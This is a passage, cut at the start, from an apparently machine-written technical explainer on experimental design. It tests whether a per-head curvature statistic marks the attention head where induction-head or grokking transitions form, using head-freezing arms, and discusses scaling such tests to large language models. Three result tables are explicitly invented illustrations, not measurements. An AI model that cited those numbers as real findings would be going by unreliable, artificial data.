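| **Transition shifts** | No clear favourite: the head speeds up learning, but others suffice | Weakly race: another head may be taking over | Signature for the statistic, though the head affects timing |
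| **Transition relocates** | Race, but the statistic misses the new site | Race, strongest case if the statistic moves to the new site | Race for the mechanism, signature for the statistic |
| **Transition unchanged** | Signature: the head's learning was not needed | Signature, or redundancy between heads | Signature, strongest case |

If the matched freeze has the same effect as the flagged freeze, the result favours the signature view, whichever row it falls in. The plan should count the effects as the same only if the 95% interval for the difference in timing lies within $\pm 0.15T$ and the mechanism forms in the same place in both arms, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

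Real runs have produced both extremes of the first row, though the statistics were for whole matrices or networks. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports that weight matrices came to use fewer directions around the transition, while those in runs that never grokked still used two to nine times as many. In contrast, Xu's commutator defect rose by a similar amount in runs that generalized and in runs without weight decay that never did.

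### An invented result that supports a unique site

| Arm | Transitions by 3.5T | Mean time | Main induction head | Largest curvature rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 of 20 | 1.00T | Flagged head in 19 | Flagged head in 18 |
| Flagged freeze | 0 of 20 | – | – | None in 17 |
| Matched freeze | 20 of 20 | 1.03T | Flagged head in 19 | Flagged head in 18 |
| Double freeze | 0 of 20 | – | – | None in 18 |
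| Complement freeze | 6 of 20 | 1.90T | Flagged head in 6 | Flagged head in 6 |

The flagged and matched freezes have opposite outcomes in all 20 seeds. If the choice of head made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided split would be about 2 in a million. Lost capacity cannot explain the split either, because both arms freeze the same number of weights at the same depth.

After unfreezing at $3.5T$, 19 of the 20 models make the transition by $5T$, and the mechanism forms in the flagged head. The freeze therefore held the transition back without permanently damaging the model. The later freeze leaves accuracy above 99%, so the head no longer has to change once the ability exists. After the reset, accuracy falls to about 50%, and the ability returns in the flagged head in every seed. The reset arm has no matched control, so where the ability returns is better evidence than how far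 accuracy falls.

The results show that, from $0.5T$ onwards, no other head could replace the flagged one within the time allowed. Showing that no other head could ever have learned the function would require freezing the flagged head from the first step. The six successful complement freezes show that learning in the flagged head was enough in those seeds, but the race view also predicts this.

This pattern would be surprising in the actual model, where each second-layer head learned the task when trained as the only head in its layer. The experimenter should first check for mistakes such as a blocked gradient. If the result remained after these checks, it would suggest that the other heads lose the ability to take over when all eight train together. A unique site is more plausible in a model where only one head has access to the necessary input.

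### An invented result that supports competition

| Arm | Transitions by 3.5T | Mean time | Main induction head | Largest curvature rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 of 20 | 1.00T | Flagged head in 19 | Flagged head in 18 |
| Flagged freeze | 20 of 20 | 1.40T | Rival in 20 | Rival in 17 |
| Matched freeze | 20 of 20 | 1.03T | Flagged head in 19 | Flagged head in 18 |
| Double freeze | 19 of 20 | 1.90T | A third head in 19 | The third head in 16 |
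| Complement freeze | 6 of 20 | 1.90T | Flagged head in 6 | Flagged head in 6 |

Here the transition happens without the flagged head, which rules out the necessity view for that head, but it comes $0.37T$ later than in the matched freeze. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of $0.20T$, this delay is about eight standard errors. The result also contradicts the signature view, because freezing the matched head neither delays the transition much nor moves it.

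The rival's strength over time can rule out redundancy. If the rival reaches an induction strength of 0.4 at $1.45T$ in the flagged freeze, where the flagged head can't learn, but only at $2.6T$ in the no-change arm, then the flagged head was delaying the rival's learning.

In the double freeze, a third head takes over from the two that are frozen. After the reset, the ability returns in the rival head in 12 seeds and in the flagged head in 8, so the function isn't tied to either one. The curvature rise moves with the mechanism in most runs, which suggests that the statistic detects whichever head is learning. In this case, the flag would be useful for identifying which head learns the ability first, but not for predicting whether the transition can be prevented.

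### An invented result that decides nothing

Runs that have not made the transition by $3.5T$ count as $3.5T$ in the averages below.

| Arm | Transitions by 3.5T | Mean time | Largest curvature rise in the flagged head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 of 20 | 1.5T | 9 of 20 |
| Flagged freeze | 15 of 20 | 1.8T | 7 of 20 |
| Matched freeze | 16 of 20 | 1.7T | 8 of 20 |

The flagged and matched freezes look alike, but this would not be enough to favour the signature view if the paired differences had a standard deviation of $0.8T$. The 95% interval for the difference in timing would then run from about $-0.27T$ to $+0.47T$, which is far too wide to meet the $\pm 0.15T$ requirement. The interval includes zero, but it also includes the $0.37T$ delay that helped to establish competition in the previous pattern.

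The flagged head often changes when a run is repeated. In the no-change arm, which differs from the parent only in rounding, the head flagged in the parent has the largest rise again in only 9 of 20 runs. That is more than the 2 or 3 expected if all eight heads were equally likely, but in most runs the experimenter froze a head that would not have been flagged a second time. The freezes were therefore not a fair test of the localization claim.

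About 40 seeds would be enough to detect a delay of $0.37T$ despite this spread, but more seeds would not make the flag more stable. To stabilize it, the experimenter needs more checkpoints, a larger set of test sequences or a different statistic, and then has to repeat the test on new seeds. Trying several statistics on the same 20 seeds and keeping the one that gives a clear result would defeat the purpose of fixing the rule in advance.

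In Billa's experiments, the effect of freezing layers on addition changed direction depending on the seed. In a separate check with three seeds, the times at which models trained without intervention learned the hard tasks typically differed between seeds by 300 to 3,600 steps.

### What changes for a large language model

Repeating the whole design on a large model would take too much compute, but part of it is feasible if the transition comes early. Kalra and colleagues analysed checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights whose main training phase used 4 trillion tokens. In Olsson and colleagues' smaller models, induction heads formed by about 5 billion tokens. If the same held for a model like OLMo-2, a run of 10 billion tokens would cover the transition and leave time for a delayed one. One seed, with its parent and seven arms, would use 80 billion tokens, or 2%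 of the main phase. All 160 runs would use 1.6 trillion, or 40%. For an ability that appears late in training, even one extra seed could take almost as much compute as the original run.

The experimenter also has to save checkpoints before the transition. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads appear. In six configurations trained with three seeds each, emergence time varied little between seeds. No comparable formula exists for most abilities, so the experimenter would have to save checkpoints often and choose afterwards which one to fork from.

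Curvature is harder to measure at this size. Kalra and colleagues note that finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations and that fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives it needs. Most studies have therefore used models with around 10 million weights. Their substitute, *critical sharpness*, takes the model's next update $\Delta\theta$ and finds the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that update would raise the loss:

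$$\lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}, \qquad \eta_c = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta) > L(\theta)\}.$$

This method usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Kalra and colleagues applied it to whole models, but an experimenter could adapt it to one head by setting the entries of $\Delta\theta$ outside that head to zero. Applying it to each of 1,000 heads would take roughly 6,000 evaluations per checkpoint.

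The adapted measure would need testing on a small model first. Momentum can push a single head in a direction that immediately raises the loss, which makes the critical sharpness $\lambda_c$ infinite. Critical sharpness can also jump when the largest eigenvalue does not, and such a jump could be mistaken for a transition. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers using the full dataset at every step, the eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then rose abruptly.

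With only one seed, control heads can partly replace repeated runs. The experimenter could make 20 forks, freezing the flagged head in one and a different matched head in each of the other 19. If the flagged head were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the longest delay. The forks would use 200 billion tokens in the example above, or 5% of the main phase. The result would apply only to that training run. Comparing separate runs at the same step would be a poor substitute for forks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that Pythia models with different seeds became sharply less similar between steps 256 and 2,000.

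Large models also have more heads that could take over, so freezing one may have no visible effect. The experimenter may have to freeze whole layers or groups of heads, which would make the conclusion less precise. The experimenter should identify the main induction head soon after the transition, before the turnover that Xu found in models of about a billion weights.

Smaller models with public checkpoints can show whether the flag is worth testing in larger ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine seeds of Pythia-14M, each with 154 checkpoints. An experimenter could compute the flag in all nine without training anything and see whether it picks heads with the same function across seeds.

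Changing the training data is another way to check the flag. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reweighted certain tokens while training a language model with 3 million parameters. The induction circuit formed earlier when tokens linked to it got more weight, and later or not at all when they got less. If the curvature rise in the flagged head shifted with the circuit in such runs, the statistic would be tracking more than a fixed stage of training. This would not show that the head is necessary, but it would help decide whether a freezing experiment is worth the compute.
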